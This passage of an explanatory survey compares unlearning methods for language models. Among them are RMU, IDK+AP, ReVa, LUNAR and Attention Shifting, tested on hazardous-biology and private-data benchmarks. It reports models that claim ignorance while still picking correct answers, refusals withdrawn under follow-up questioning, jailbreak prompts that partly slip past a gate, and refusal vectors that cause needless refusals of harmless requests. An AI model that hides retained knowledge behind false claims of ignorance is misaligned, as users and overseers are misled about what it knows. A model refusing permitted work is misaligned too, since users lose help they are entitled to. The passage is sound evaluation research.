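- The **choose-other rate** is the same share after Gu and colleagues replace the text of the fifth option with an irrelevant sentence, "I like the weather in California."

A model that picks the fifth option because of its meaning should have a high choose-IDK rate and a low choose-other rate.

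The second asking happens only when the model has refused. The follow-up is "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?", and the model has to reply yes or no. In formula,

$$\text{rate after second asking}=\text{rejection rate}\times\frac{\text{questions refused both times}}{\text{questions refused the first time}}$$

Gu and colleagues took a Zephyr model already treated with RMU and briefly trained it with IDK+AP. It refused about 761 of 1,200 questions (63.4%) at first, but about 314 (26.2%) after the follow-up, so it kept about 41% of its refusals. The original Zephyr refused only about 22 questions at first, but it still refused 18 of them after the follow-up.

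The follow-up asks only for a yes or a no, so a model can withdraw its claim of ignorance by replying "No" without revealing the answer. RMU had also removed most of the knowledge beforehand, so for many of those 447 questions there was probably little left to reveal. It is unclear how this reply should be scored. Gu and colleagues describe "No" as a change of position, but the refusal-detection program they reuse in the second round counts a bare "No." as a refusal.

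### Refusing while still knowing

Gu and colleagues report both accuracy and refusals for the second model. They call it Llama 3 in the results table but Qwen 3 in the text, so it is unclear which one they used.

| Training | Multiple-choice accuracy | Refuses open questions | Picks "I don't know" | Picks the weather sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 71.1% | 5.9% | 12.1% | 2.4% |
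| IDK+AP | 70.7% | 15.0% | 9.8% | 1.9% |
| Gradient difference | 27.8% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| NPO | 27.7% | 0.2% | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| SimNPO | 28.4% | 0.0% | 57.2% | 57.2% |

After IDK+AP, the model refused more open questions but got only about five fewer of 1,270 multiple-choice questions right. Even when it could choose "I don't know", it did so slightly less often than the original model. On Zephyr, IDK+AP produced a higher refusal rate, and accuracy again stayed high. Gu and colleagues call this masked knowledge.

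A multiple-choice leak matters more when few answers are possible. Someone who wants Okell's email address must already know or guess it to list it as an option, so the model could at most confirm a guess. But a question about whether she won her lawsuit has only two possible answers, so a model that still picks the right one reveals the outcome.

A high refusal rate doesn't always mean that a model still has the knowledge. Sun and colleagues showed this with a model they trained to treat all options as equally likely. They consider a fact forgotten when the model is as uncertain about it as a model that never saw it. They measured this uncertainty with entropy, which is highest when all the options are equally likely, and their model came close to the entropy of a random choice.

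### Picking the last option, whatever it says

Models unlearned with NPO and SimNPO have high choose-IDK rates, but they pick the weather sentence just as often when it replaces "I don't know" as the fifth option. They have learned to avoid the four real options, so they choose the fifth regardless of its meaning.

Even that habit depends on the layout of the question. Gu and colleagues list seven layouts, which differ in such things as line breaks and whether the options have capital or small letters. A variant of NPO designed to resist later tampering scored 57.14%, or four sevenths, on both rates, with a standard deviation of 49.49 points between layouts. Both figures are what you would get if the model always picked the last option in four layouts and never in the other three. Gradient difference hardly ever picked the last option on this model, so the habit isn't universal among these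 methods either.

Gu and colleagues then repeated the test on Zephyr with the extra option in a random position among the five. The NPO model picked "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the weather sentence 17.7%, and the SimNPO model picked them 20.8% and 19.9% of the time. Random guessing would pick the extra option 20% of the time. On this fairer test, the original model distinguished the two options better than any of the unlearned models, picking "I don't know" 9.9% of the time and the weather sentence 3.7%. The gap between the two rates was under three points for all five unlearned models tested.

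These models were badly damaged in other ways. On Zephyr, four of the five gradient-ascent models each got exactly 53 general-knowledge questions right, compared with 1,591 before unlearning. The identical scores suggest that all four had collapsed into much the same useless behaviour. SimNPO did better, with 1,332 correct.

Accuracy near 25% doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, either. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) told models that their answer to a WMDP-Bio question was wrong and made them choose again from the other three options. Guessing would give 33%. On Llama 3, the gradient-ascent model chose correctly 68% of the time and the NPO model 60%, though both had scored about 25% on the first try. The original model scored only 49%, but the questions it had got wrong were presumably harder.

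### Forgetting without admitting it

RMU preserves the rest of the model much better. After RMU, Zephyr got 1,597 general-knowledge questions right, slightly more than before, and its MMLU score fell by only one point. In Pan and Wang's forced second choice, Llama 3 scored 37% after RMU and Zephyr scored 35%, both close to guessing.

RMU refused only 1.4% of open questions on the forgotten material, compared with 1.9% before unlearning. Both figures are below the 2.3% of ordinary replies that the refusal detector wrongly flagged when Gu and colleagues compared it with GPT-4.1 mini's labels, so the real rate could be close to zero. RMU's refusal rate stayed poor even when the instructions told the model to refuse if it wasn't confident. The other two scrambling methods refused 8.8% and 3.6% of the questions.

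After unlearning, a model can give a fluent but false answer instead of the correct one, as with the description of Vioxx, or it can produce nonsense. In an example from *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, a model treated with RMU answered a question about a biosecurity risk with "it is not the way it is added by someone". The false answer is worse for most users because nonsense is easier to recognize as wrong.

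RMU's forgetting is also incomplete. In the same benchmark, 16% of its replies to open questions still supported the correct answer, compared with 70% for the original model and 2% for NPO. Pan and Wang suspect that some of RMU's apparent robustness comes from rigidity rather than deeper erasure. When they told Llama 3 that its answer was wrong but left all four options available, the RMU version changed its answer only 18% of the time, while the original almost always did. The forced second choice is better evidence that the model has lost the knowledge, because a rigid model couldn't repeat its first answer there.

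Refusal training after RMU teaches the model to admit that it doesn't know, but this behavior is unstable, as the 41% figure shows. Gu and colleagues propose a remedy, ReVa, which, like RMU, works on the model's internal states.

### Is an unstable refusal a lie?

Gu and colleagues count it as dishonest when a model refuses and then backs down after a mild follow-up. This is reasonable if the model said "I don't know" and then gave the answer, but harder to justify if it only answered "No" when asked whether it was sure.

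The refusals used in training weaken the charge further. Gu and colleagues' examples for IDK+AP include "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism." A model that gives this refusal is stating a policy without making any claim about what it knows. If someone then asks whether it is really sure it doesn't know, a model that has kept the knowledge may be honest in replying "No."

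Models also change their answers without unlearning. When Pan and Wang asked the original Llama 3 model to reconsider its answers, with no hint that they were wrong, it changed 31% of them, and its accuracy fell only from 66.9% to 65.5%. An unlearned model that changes its answer may therefore be showing an ordinary weakness of chat models. A fairer test of honesty would compare how often a model abandons true claims of ignorance with how often it abandons correct answers.

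The evidence also comes only from hazardous biology. A model may have seen a private fact, such as Okell's address, only a few times and a passage of a copyrighted book very often, so IDK+AP might hide either one better or worse than it hides biology.

### When is a refusal over intact knowledge good enough?

A reliable refusal may be enough if a company runs a chatbot on its own servers and wants it to stop giving out Okell's address. Customers can only type questions, the company can change the model at any time, and the harm comes from disclosure. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, IDK+AP cut the share of open replies that supported the correct answer from 70% to 7%, a large reduction even if the model could still pick the answer from a list. The company should still test the refusal with follow-up questions and lists of options. It should also have the model say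 it can't share the address, since "I don't know" would be false.

The same benchmark found that jailbreak prompts hardly affected IDK+AP, but this is limited evidence in favour of refusals. The benchmark measured the effect by multiple-choice accuracy, and by that measure models trained with refusal methods had forgotten least to begin with. The attack therefore had less to recover.

A refusal isn't enough if the company has promised to delete the data, because the address is still in the model. It also isn't enough for hazardous knowledge in a model that anyone can download, since users can change the model as well as question it. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) also warn in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* that refusals make it obvious whose data a developer was asked to remove, so a refusal could reveal Okell's request while the model still contains her address.

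### Forgotten content can come back

Companies often train a model further on their own data before using it, which can accidentally undo unlearning. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark that shares its name with one of the scrambling methods above, found that training on harmless text can partly restore what a model seemed to have forgotten. The effect was stronger when the new text overlapped more with the forgotten material.

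According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), harmless training that leaves out the forgotten content tends to bring it back in an unlearned model, but should not produce it in a reference model retrained without it. The content's return is therefore a sign that the unlearned model had kept some of it.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Unlearning may change which answers a model tends to give while leaving the structure that holds the knowledge in place, and later training can then reverse this change. The explanation covers gradient ascent and NPO, but only for knowledge gained in fine-tuning, as in TOFU, and not for knowledge from pretraining, such as the biology in WMDP.

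In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, further training on related material undid more of the forgetting than training on unrelated tasks did. RMU withstood unrelated training better than NPO, while NPO withstood related training better. Gu and colleagues didn't test the effect of further training, so their results don't show whether a stable "I don't know" would survive it.

Forgetting can last longer than these results suggest. *Unlearning That Lasts*, whose method trains a model to reply "No idea", reports 3% accuracy on the forgotten facts after further training, both on unrelated data and on the neighbouring questions of the retain set. This held only for the longer of its two unlearning runs. When the later training included some of the forgotten topics, accuracy on the others was 5% at first and rose to 15% as training continued.

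## Can changing the model's internal states produce steadier refusals?

IDK+AP trains a model to start its reply with a refusal but leaves most of the knowledge in place. RMU removes much more of the knowledge, but the model hardly ever answers that it doesn't know. Several newer objectives are designed to both remove the knowledge and produce refusals, by setting a target for the model's internal states as it reads a question rather than for the words it writes.

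Some of these objectives act on activations, as RMU does. Others act on attention, which controls how much each token draws on the tokens before it. A layer gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. When the model is about to write Tomasin Okell's address, most of the weight might fall on "Okell" and "address", and little on "the".

### Moving forget questions to where the model already refuses

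Most chat models already decline some requests. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, reuse that ability instead of teaching the model a new reply. They collect reference prompts that the model turns down, which are either harmful requests or 200 questions about things that don't exist, such as imaginary countries. They then average the activations at one layer over these prompts and over the forget set, and take the difference:

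$$v=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_{\text{ref}}}\big[a_0(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\big[a_0(x)\big]$$

Here $D_{\text{ref}}$ is the set of reference prompts and $a_0(x)$ is the original model's activation for prompt $x$. *TULIP* (2026) writes the training loss as

$$L_{\text{LUNAR}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\big\|a_\theta(x)-a_0(x)-c\,v\big\|+\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\big\|a_\theta(x)-a_0(x)\big\|$$

where $c$ sets the size of the shift. The first term moves each forget question by $c\,v$, and the second keeps retain questions where they were. Only one matrix in the chosen layer needs to change.

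Suppose each activation had two numbers, averaging (5, −1) over the reference prompts and (2, 1) over the forget set. Then $v$ is (3, −2). With $c=1$, a question about Okell's address at (2.5, 1.2) moves to (5.5, −0.8), and a question about her lawsuit at (1.5, 0.8) moves to (4.5, −1.2). The two questions stay as far apart as before, whereas RMU would push both to the same point. This may be why LUNAR's refusals fit the question. When asked for the date of a contract between two invented companies, the model named both companies and said it couldn't determine the effective date.

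With harmful reference prompts, the model might refuse to give Okell's address on the grounds that the question is dangerous. Shen and colleagues therefore choose the layer at which replies are closest in meaning to a plain statement that the model can't answer and furthest from unrelated reasons for refusing, such as harm.

They score each method by its distance from a perfect result:

$$\text{Deviation}=100\sqrt{F^2+(1-R)^2}$$

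$F$ and $R$ measure how much the model's answers overlap in wording with the correct answers on forget and retain questions, respectively. On PISTOL, the benchmark of invented contracts, LUNAR had a deviation of 7.8 on Llama 2 (lower is better), which means that $R$ was at least 0.92. The best older method, a form of DPO, scored 22.8. On TOFU with the same model, the scores were almost equal, at 14.9 and 15.2, though LUNAR had a clear lead on Gemma and Qwen models.

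The retrained reference model scored only 34.1 on PISTOL. It invents dates for contracts it has never seen, and some words in those guesses match the right answers. LUNAR does better than retraining by this measure because it aims for a different reply.

The refusals held up when users reworded the questions, and the model's responses had an overlap of at most 0.04 with the forgotten answers. When Shen and colleagues tried to undo the unlearning by skipping the changed layers, the overlap rose to between 0.12 and 0.15, which they attribute to single matching words and lucky guesses. None of their robustness tests involves asking the model whether it is sure, so they provide little evidence about the weakness that Gu and colleagues found in other refusals.

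Shen and colleagues acknowledge that LUNAR depends on the model already having a usable refusal. Guang and colleagues used a similar shift in their warm start, but it produced few refusals until reinforcement learning strengthened the behavior.

### ReVa adds the refusal after the forgetting

ReVa, by Gu and colleagues, starts from a model already unlearned with RMU. They instruct the model to admit when it doesn't know, and give it 20 questions that nobody could expect it to answer, such as how many neurons are in the brain of a John Smith born in Springfield, Illinois, in 1990.

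They record the activations at the last token before the model starts its reply, when it has read the whole question, and average them over the 20 questions. The result is a refusal direction $r$ for each layer. ReVa then minimizes

$$L_{\text{ReVa}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\big\|a_\theta(t)-c\,r\big\|^2\Big]$$

This is RMU's forget term with $r$ in place of the random direction. As before, $a_\theta(t)$ is the activation for token $t$ at the chosen layer, $|x|$ is the number of tokens in the forget text, and $c$ (0.8 here) controls the strength of the push. Training also includes a heavily weighted retain term on Wikipedia text.

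The forget texts are scientific papers, so the training includes no examples of refusing a question. ReVa relies on the refusal state carrying over from reading a paper about a pathogen to answering a question about one.

Gu and colleagues compared ReVa with IDK+AP refusal training on the same RMU model. The table shows results for Zephyr on the WMDP-Bio questions.

| Training | Refuses at first | Still refuses after a second asking | Picks "I don't know" in multiple choice |
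|---|---|---|---|
| RMU alone | 1.4% | 0.2% | 8.8% |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.4% | 26.2% | 19.3% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% | 7.2% |

ReVa and refusal training produce first refusals about equally often, but ReVa's are steadier. Three-quarters of them remain after the follow-up, compared with about two-fifths for refusal training. ReVa's refusals are also mostly true, because the model answered only 30.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly after unlearning, compared with 64.7% before and 25% for guessing.

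The results were less encouraging in a longer test, in which Gu and colleagues reworded and repeated the question for up to five rounds in total. The refusal rate fell by about a fifth each round, from 64.0% to 51.5%, 41.2%, 31.8% and finally 25.5%, with no sign of levelling off. A persistent user would get past most refusals, though the model would usually have little left to reveal.

ReVa gave a much steadier result when it followed BLUR, another method that scrambles internal states. The model refused 64.3% of questions at first and 63.0% after they were asked a second time. Gu and colleagues don't explain the large difference between the two starting points, and the test is worth repeating to see whether the difference holds.

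In multiple choice, the model almost always picks one of the four substantive answers, even when "I don't know" is available. The 7.2% rate for choosing "I don't know" may be too high. The appendix gives 3.2% for what appears to be the same model, and 3.5% when the option is an irrelevant sentence about the weather. If those figures are right, the option's meaning had almost no effect on how often the model chose it. The 19.3% for refusal training is not a clear success either, because it varied widely with the layout of the question. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that ReVa remains weak on multiple choice. A refusal state may mainly affect how the model begins a sentence, which would not help when the prompt requires a single letter.

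ReVa took 5.9 minutes to train, compared with 210.7 for IDK+AP. The IDK+AP figure is for five passes through the data, while the refusal training after RMU used two, so the gap in training time for the comparison above is probably smaller but still large.

ReVa fails without RMU, the method that does the forgetting. Applying ReVa directly to the original Zephyr model produced refusals on about 2% of the forget questions and left accuracy unchanged. Gu and colleagues describe this as superficial refusal, but the model hardly refused at all.

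### Turning attention away from the facts

Attention Shifting changes which tokens the model attends to, rather than editing its activations. In *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that the words carrying a fact, such as names and places, attract much of the attention when a model recalls it. On TOFU, they treat nouns, verbs and other content words as fact-bearing. On messier text, they identify these words by masking one token at a time and measuring how much the model's uncertainty about the next token changes.

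If $a_j$ is the original attention weight on token $j$, and $s_j$ is 1 for a fact-bearing token and 0 for any other, the suppressed weight is

$$\hat a_j=\frac{a_j\,(1-\lambda s_j)}{\sum_k a_k\,(1-\lambda s_k)}$$

$\lambda$ sets how much attention to remove, and the division makes the weights add up to one again. Suppose the weights on "Okell", "address", "is" and "the" are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. With $\lambda=0.99$, the value used in the main experiments, they become about 0.02, 0.01, 0.72 and 0.24. Almost all the attention is now on "is" and "the", which carry no information about Okell.

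For retain examples, the method does the opposite and slightly raises the weights on the important words. The loss combines both:

$$L_{\text{AS}}(\theta)=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\Big[\sum \mathrm{KL}\big(A_\theta\,\|\,A^{\text{sup}}\big)\Big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\Big[\sum \mathrm{KL}\big(A^{\text{rein}}\,\|\,A_\theta\big)\Big]$$

$A_\theta$ is the model's current attention, $A^{\text{sup}}$ and $A^{\text{rein}}$ are the suppressed and reinforced targets, and the sums run over every set of attention weights in every layer. The weight $\alpha$ changes during training to balance forgetting against retention. Training updates only about 17 million added parameters and leaves the model's original 6.8 billion unchanged.

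Tan and colleagues tested the method on TOFU with Llama 2. The forget set is five fictitious authors, the neighbours are other fictitious authors, and general knowledge covers real authors and world facts. The older methods in the table include ordinary retain training.

| Method | Overlap on forget questions (ROUGE-L) | Forget quality | Accuracy on neighbours | Accuracy on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
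| Before unlearning | | | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Attention Shifting | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Attention Shifting forgets roughly as much as the other two methods on the overlap measure and retains more. Accuracy on the neighbours rises, probably because reinforcement acts partly as extra training on similar material. Its forget quality, which compares it with a retrained model, is the lowest of the three but still passes. Tan and colleagues argue that this comparison is a poor guide when refusing is better than guessing.

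Attention Shifting was also tested on the Training Data Extraction Challenge (TDEC), which contains text that the small GPT-Neo models memorized in their original training, including code, web addresses and emails. At an equal level of forgetting, it kept accuracy up to 10% higher than earlier methods did. It did less well on TDEC than on TOFU because the important words are harder to identify in messy text.

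GPT-4 compared the TOFU replies with the original answers and found that none repeated the forgotten fact or invented a new one. But the sample replies are "Nobody knows.", "blank." and "nobody." Replies this short leave little room for hallucination, and "Nobody knows" is false as an answer to where an author was born. The gradient-ascent and NPO models in the same experiments also produced strings of "nobody", so these short replies may be broken text that happens to resemble a refusal.

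The zero hallucination rate also depends on near-total suppression. With $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 0.6, about 60% of replies were hallucinations, and at 0.8 the rate was 48%. It was 26% when the method suppressed 40% of the tokens in each example instead of the usual 60%. Tan and colleagues explain that milder suppression spreads attention thinly over uninformative words, so the model loses focus but keeps generating text. Even at full strength, 5% to 7% of replies contained made-up content when the question was reworded or contained noise.

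In one example, the model no longer gave the birth date of Jaime Vasquez, a fictitious author, but still described his work at literary festivals. NAUF can't do this because it refuses every question about a protected person. This is only a single example, though, and the reply about his birth date trailed off into garbled text.

Tan and colleagues admit that their method suppresses behaviour without fully erasing the knowledge. Traces may remain in the model's internal states, where probing could expose them, and further training on the forgotten data could restore the knowledge. This seems inconsistent with their description of the hallucination result as complete unlearning. They didn't test whether the model still answers "Nobody knows" after a follow-up question, so it is unknown whether the method makes refusals steadier.

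### Do the refusals spread to other questions?

The model already uses its refusal state for many requests, so pushing some questions towards it could easily affect others. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), unlearning that added a refusal vector to the model's internal states also made the model refuse harmless instructions, while a random vector had only a marginal effect.

Gu and colleagues don't report how often the ReVa model refuses retain questions, but widespread new refusals would have lowered its general-knowledge score. It answered 1,592 general-knowledge questions correctly, against 1,591 before unlearning and 1,512 after RMU and refusal training. It also followed instructions on 94.6% of test questions, down from 99.0% before unlearning but above the 86.8% after refusal training. These questions are mostly far from the forget set. Questions near it, such as how vaccines work, would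 be a better test for needless refusals, but neither the general-knowledge test nor the Wikipedia text used for retention was designed to include them.

LUNAR's evidence is similar. Shen and colleagues made models forget individual facts from their original training, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. Word overlap on the retained facts was about 0.98 for Llama 2 and Qwen, which leaves little room for refusals, but only 0.86 for Gemma. The score doesn't distinguish refusals from wrong answers, so it's unclear which lowered Gemma's result.

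A developer can also limit the spread by changing internal states only for questions close to the forget texts. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) does this without any training. Its method, GUARD-IT, groups the forget texts by topic and stores the average activation of each group. When a question arrives, a small separate model compares it with the groups. If it is close enough to one of them, GUARD-IT turns the question's activation away from the stored direction without changing its length. All other questions pass through the original model.

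On TOFU, model utility stayed within 0.01 of its original value for all three Llama models tested. Applying a single vector to every question, with no gate, cut the smallest model's utility to zero. The gate opened for only 1% of unrelated questions, but it opened for only 86% of the forget questions, and for 74% when a jailbreak prompt surrounded them. The remaining forget questions reached the unmodified model.

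GUARD-IT is designed to match the retrained reference model, which guesses rather than refuses. Turani and colleagues also tested a version that kept the gate but added an instruction to refuse. Its replies had a ROUGE-L of 0.80 with the forgotten answers on the 1% task, so the instruction seems to have had little effect. Steering activations gave a lower score of 0.50, but that is still high for a refusal. They also tested CAST, an earlier method that steers a model towards refusal only under certain conditions. On the 1% task, it left the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter models with most of their memorized answers. None of these experiments combined GUARD-IT's gate with a refusal direction of the kind LUNAR and ReVa use.

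The forgotten content also stays in the parameters, as Turani and colleagues say, and anyone with the model's files can remove the gate. The stored directions need protecting too, because they come from the forget data. To stop its model from giving out Okell's address, a company would have to keep a numerical record derived from the page she asked it to forget.

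## How do the methods compare on forgetting, accuracy and abstention?

Each team chose the model, forget set and scores for testing its own method. The table shows their main results. "Word overlap" is ROUGE-L, and "after" marks a value reported without a starting value. The last two columns show whether a team's scores separate needless refusals and false replies from other errors.

| Method | Reply it trains | Benchmark and model | Forgetting, before → after | Retained knowledge, before → after | Needless refusals counted? | False replies counted? |
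|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLearn | Vague answer | KnowUnDo privacy, Llama 2 7B | Forgetting rate 0.02 → 0.88 | Retention rate 0.98 → 0.74 | No | No |
| AltPO | Plausible wrong answer | TOFU 10%, Llama 2 7B | Forget quality $2.2\times10^{-20}$ → 0.74 | Model utility 0.62 → 0.62 | No | No |
| CiPO | Wrong answer with reasoning | Questions on public figures, DeepSeek 8B | Correct answers 80% → 32% | Correct answers 79% → 81% | No | No |
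| IDK+AP | Stock refusal | TOFU 10%, Llama 2 7B | Forget efficacy 0.74 after | Utility 0.75 after | No | No |
| NAUF, KL penalty | Refusal naming the person | RETURN, Llama 3 8B | Lost 93.7% of its accuracy | Kept 67.8% of its accuracy | No | No |
| RULE, GRPO | Refusal naming the person | RWKU, Llama 3 8B | Word overlap 76.9 → 27.7 | Word overlap on neighbours 87.6 → 73.7 | No | Partly, by a judge's truthfulness rating |
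| ASRU | Refusal that fits the question | Fictional people with pictures, Qwen3-VL 8B | Word overlap 0.600 → 0.398 | Word overlap 0.570 → 0.540 | No | No |
| LUNAR | The model's existing refusal | PISTOL, Llama 2 | Word overlap at most 0.08 after | Word overlap at least 0.92 after | No | No |
| RMU, then ReVa | The model's refusal state | WMDP-Bio, Zephyr 7B | Multiple-choice accuracy 64.7% → 30.6% | General questions right 1,591 → 1,592 | No | No |
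| Attention Shifting | None written | TOFU, five authors, Llama 2 7B | Word overlap 0.16 after | Accuracy on neighbours 0.70 → 0.76 | No | Yes, on forget questions |

*Unlearning That Lasts*, which isn't in the table, counted refusals on questions about neighbouring topics. The checks for false replies in the RULE and Attention Shifting rows cover only questions about what the model was meant to forget. None of these scores measures how many new false statements a model makes about the people it was meant to remember.

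### Why the rows cannot be ranked

The forgetting column mixes different measures. ReLearn's 0.88 is a share of replies, while AltPO's 0.74 is a p-value, whose size means little once it is above 0.05. Mekala and colleagues got p-values of 0.94 for AltPO on TOFU's 1% task and 0.26 on the 5% task.

The size of the forget set can also change how the methods rank. In the same tests, IdkPO had better forget quality than NPO on the 1% task (0.60 against 0.46) but worse on the 10% task.

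KnowUnDo's retained questions are about the same people as its forget questions, while the retained questions used for ReVa are general and mostly on topics far from hazardous biology.

Some models are also damaged before unlearning begins, because TOFU and MUSE first train them on the material they will later have to forget. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* found that this extra training substantially lowered models' scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions. When a TOFU experiment shows no loss of utility, this means no loss beyond the earlier damage.

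The comparisons also depend on which methods are included and how they are run. Xu and colleagues left out every method that changes internal states, including RMU, because they thought such methods struggle to balance forgetting and retention. Tan and colleagues prepared the data in the same way for every method, without the paraphrasing or calibration that particular methods use. They did this for fairness, but any method that depends on those steps has to run without them.

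Almost every team compared its method with NPO, but NPO's own results vary too much for it to serve as a common yardstick. Mekala and colleagues found that NPO kept all of the model's utility on TOFU after the model forgot 20 authors. Tan and colleagues used the same benchmark and the same size of Llama 2, and found that NPO with a retain term halved accuracy on neighbouring authors after the model forgot only five.

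The RWKU results that Pang, Zhang and colleagues give for the original model, NPO, SimNPO and RULE match those in the RULE paper to the last decimal. The two papers therefore contain a single measurement of these methods, and their agreement does not confirm the results.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

Suppose two unlearned models answer the same 100 retain questions. Before unlearning, the original model got 90 right and 10 wrong, and never abstained.

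| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 18 | 2 | 80% | 81.6% |
| Model B | 80 | 2 | 18 | 80% | 97.6% |

Models A and B have the same plain accuracy, but when they answer, A is wrong almost one time in five and B one time in 41. A user who can't check the answers would be much better off with model B.

ROUGE-L is worse than plain accuracy here because it can give a higher score to the model that states more falsehoods. For example, if the question is who runs the pottery next to Tomasin Okell's, the reference answer might be "Marta Finch runs the pottery next door". The wrong answer "Colin Webb runs the pottery next door" shares five of the seven words, so it scores 0.71, while "I don't know" scores 0. If every right answer scores 1 and every wrong answer follows this pattern, model A averages 0.93 and model B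 averages 0.81.

The reward that Zhang, Jin and colleagues use in RULE has the same bias, because it gives half a point for a wrong answer to a boundary question and none for a refusal. Model A would average 0.89 points per question and model B 0.81.

Counting correct, wrong and abstained replies separately would let readers apply their own priorities. If a wrong answer costs $w$ points and an abstention costs $a$, model B's total is higher than model A's by

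$$(80 - 2w - 18a) - (80 - 18w - 2a) = 16\,(w - a)$$

Model B is therefore better whenever a falsehood does more harm than a refusal. A falsehood surely does more harm when the question is about medicines, but a refusal may do more harm in a trivia game.

Given the original model's results, at most 10 of model B's 18 abstentions can be on questions that the original model got wrong, so at least eight are needless refusals. The other 10 could be improvements, if the model now abstains where it used to answer wrongly. Likewise, at least eight of model A's wrong answers are new errors. Comparing the replies question by question would give the exact numbers.

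Gu and colleagues recognize this ambiguity in their own count of correct general-knowledge answers, which they say can fall because of lost knowledge, worse instruction-following or too many refusals. They could have used their existing refusal detector to separate refusals from the other two causes. The detector wrongly flags about two in 100 ordinary replies, which is enough to make model A's count of two abstentions unreliable but not to hide the difference between 2 and 18.

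ROUGE, which four rows of the table use to measure forgetting, is also a weak guide to it. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) tested the common measures on 60 small models, half of which had learned the facts in TOFU's forget set. When a model that had learned the facts was paired at random with one that hadn't, ROUGE gave the first a higher score 79% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Comparing replies with a reworded reference answer raised this to 89%, probably because a model could no longer score by copying the original sentence pattern. The truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers, reached 95%.

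Dorna and colleagues also trained unlearned models briefly on the forget set to see how quickly each score recovered. For example, if a reference model's ROUGE score rises from 0.4 to 0.6 while an unlearned model's rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the unlearned model has gained twice as much from the same training. It probably still held some of the knowledge, which its initial score of 0.2 did not reflect. They divide the reference model's rise by the unlearned model's, which gives 0.5 here, and cap the result at 1. ROUGE scored 0.48 overall on this test.

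### One team, eight methods

Dorna and colleagues also compared eight unlearning methods under one protocol. They used TOFU's 10% task and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and allotted each method 27 tuning runs. They then scored the best version of each method in three areas:

- **Forgetting** combines four measures of how much of the true answer the model can still produce or recognize.
- **Privacy** uses membership inference attacks, which guess from a model's predictions whether it trained on a given text. A method scores well if the attacks work about as well on its model as on the retrained reference model.
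- **Utility** combines TOFU's model utility with the fluency of replies about the forgotten authors, relative to the model before unlearning.

The overall scores are harmonic means. UNDIAL trains the model towards its own predictions after lowering the score of each token to forget.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall, with privacy | Overall, without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
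| Retrained reference model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IDK fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

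Gradient difference is last with privacy and first without it. The reference model, which never saw the forget set, scores only 0.31 on forgetting. A method that scores far above that has pushed the true answers below what an ignorant model would give them, which makes the model easy for the attacks to spot. Without privacy, the ranking rewards this excess, and six of the eight methods beat the reference model. (The paper prints 0.58 for the reference model in both rankings, but the harmonic mean of its forgetting and utility scores is 0.47.)

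Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by forgetting and utility alone, because a developer normally has no reference model to compare with. This could favor settings that made a model forget too much, so the three privacy scores of 0.06 may be due as much to the way settings were chosen as to the methods. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking changes drastically with the scoring scheme, and leave open which scheme is right.

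This comparison isn't independent for AltPO, since its two lead authors also designed that method. Even so, AltPO comes well behind SimNPO and RMU in the main ranking.

IDK fine-tuning scores only 0.08 on forgetting, partly because a model can score poorly on the forgetting measures even if it refuses to answer. One measure, extraction strength, is 1 minus the share of the true answer that the model must see before it can complete the rest. Suppose a model refuses when a customer asks for Okell's address, but completes the address correctly after seeing the first of its ten tokens. Its extraction strength is 0.9, almost as high as if it had forgotten nothing. Measures like this are more appropriate when the request is to delete data than when it is to stop disclosing it.

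### Twelve methods on hazardous biology

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* compared twelve methods on WMDP with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. It ranked each method on forgetting and on utility, using multiple-choice and open-ended questions for both, and averaged the four ranks. RMU came first and IDK+AP came last. SimNPO was the best of the methods that suppress the old answer, and IdkPO was the best of those that train refusals. The paper's first author also led the work on SimNPO, but it did not rank first.

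The refusal methods have different strengths, which an average rank hides. After IDK+AP, only 7% of replies to open questions still supported the correct answer, compared with 24% after IdkPO and 38% after ELM, which trains a model to write as if it were a novice in the subject. Two other automatic judges gave almost the same figures. The paper's text calls IdkPO the best refusal method on open questions, which contradicts these results. IdkPO's advantage is that it preserves utility, with scores on following instructions and school mathematics that stayed close to the original model's.

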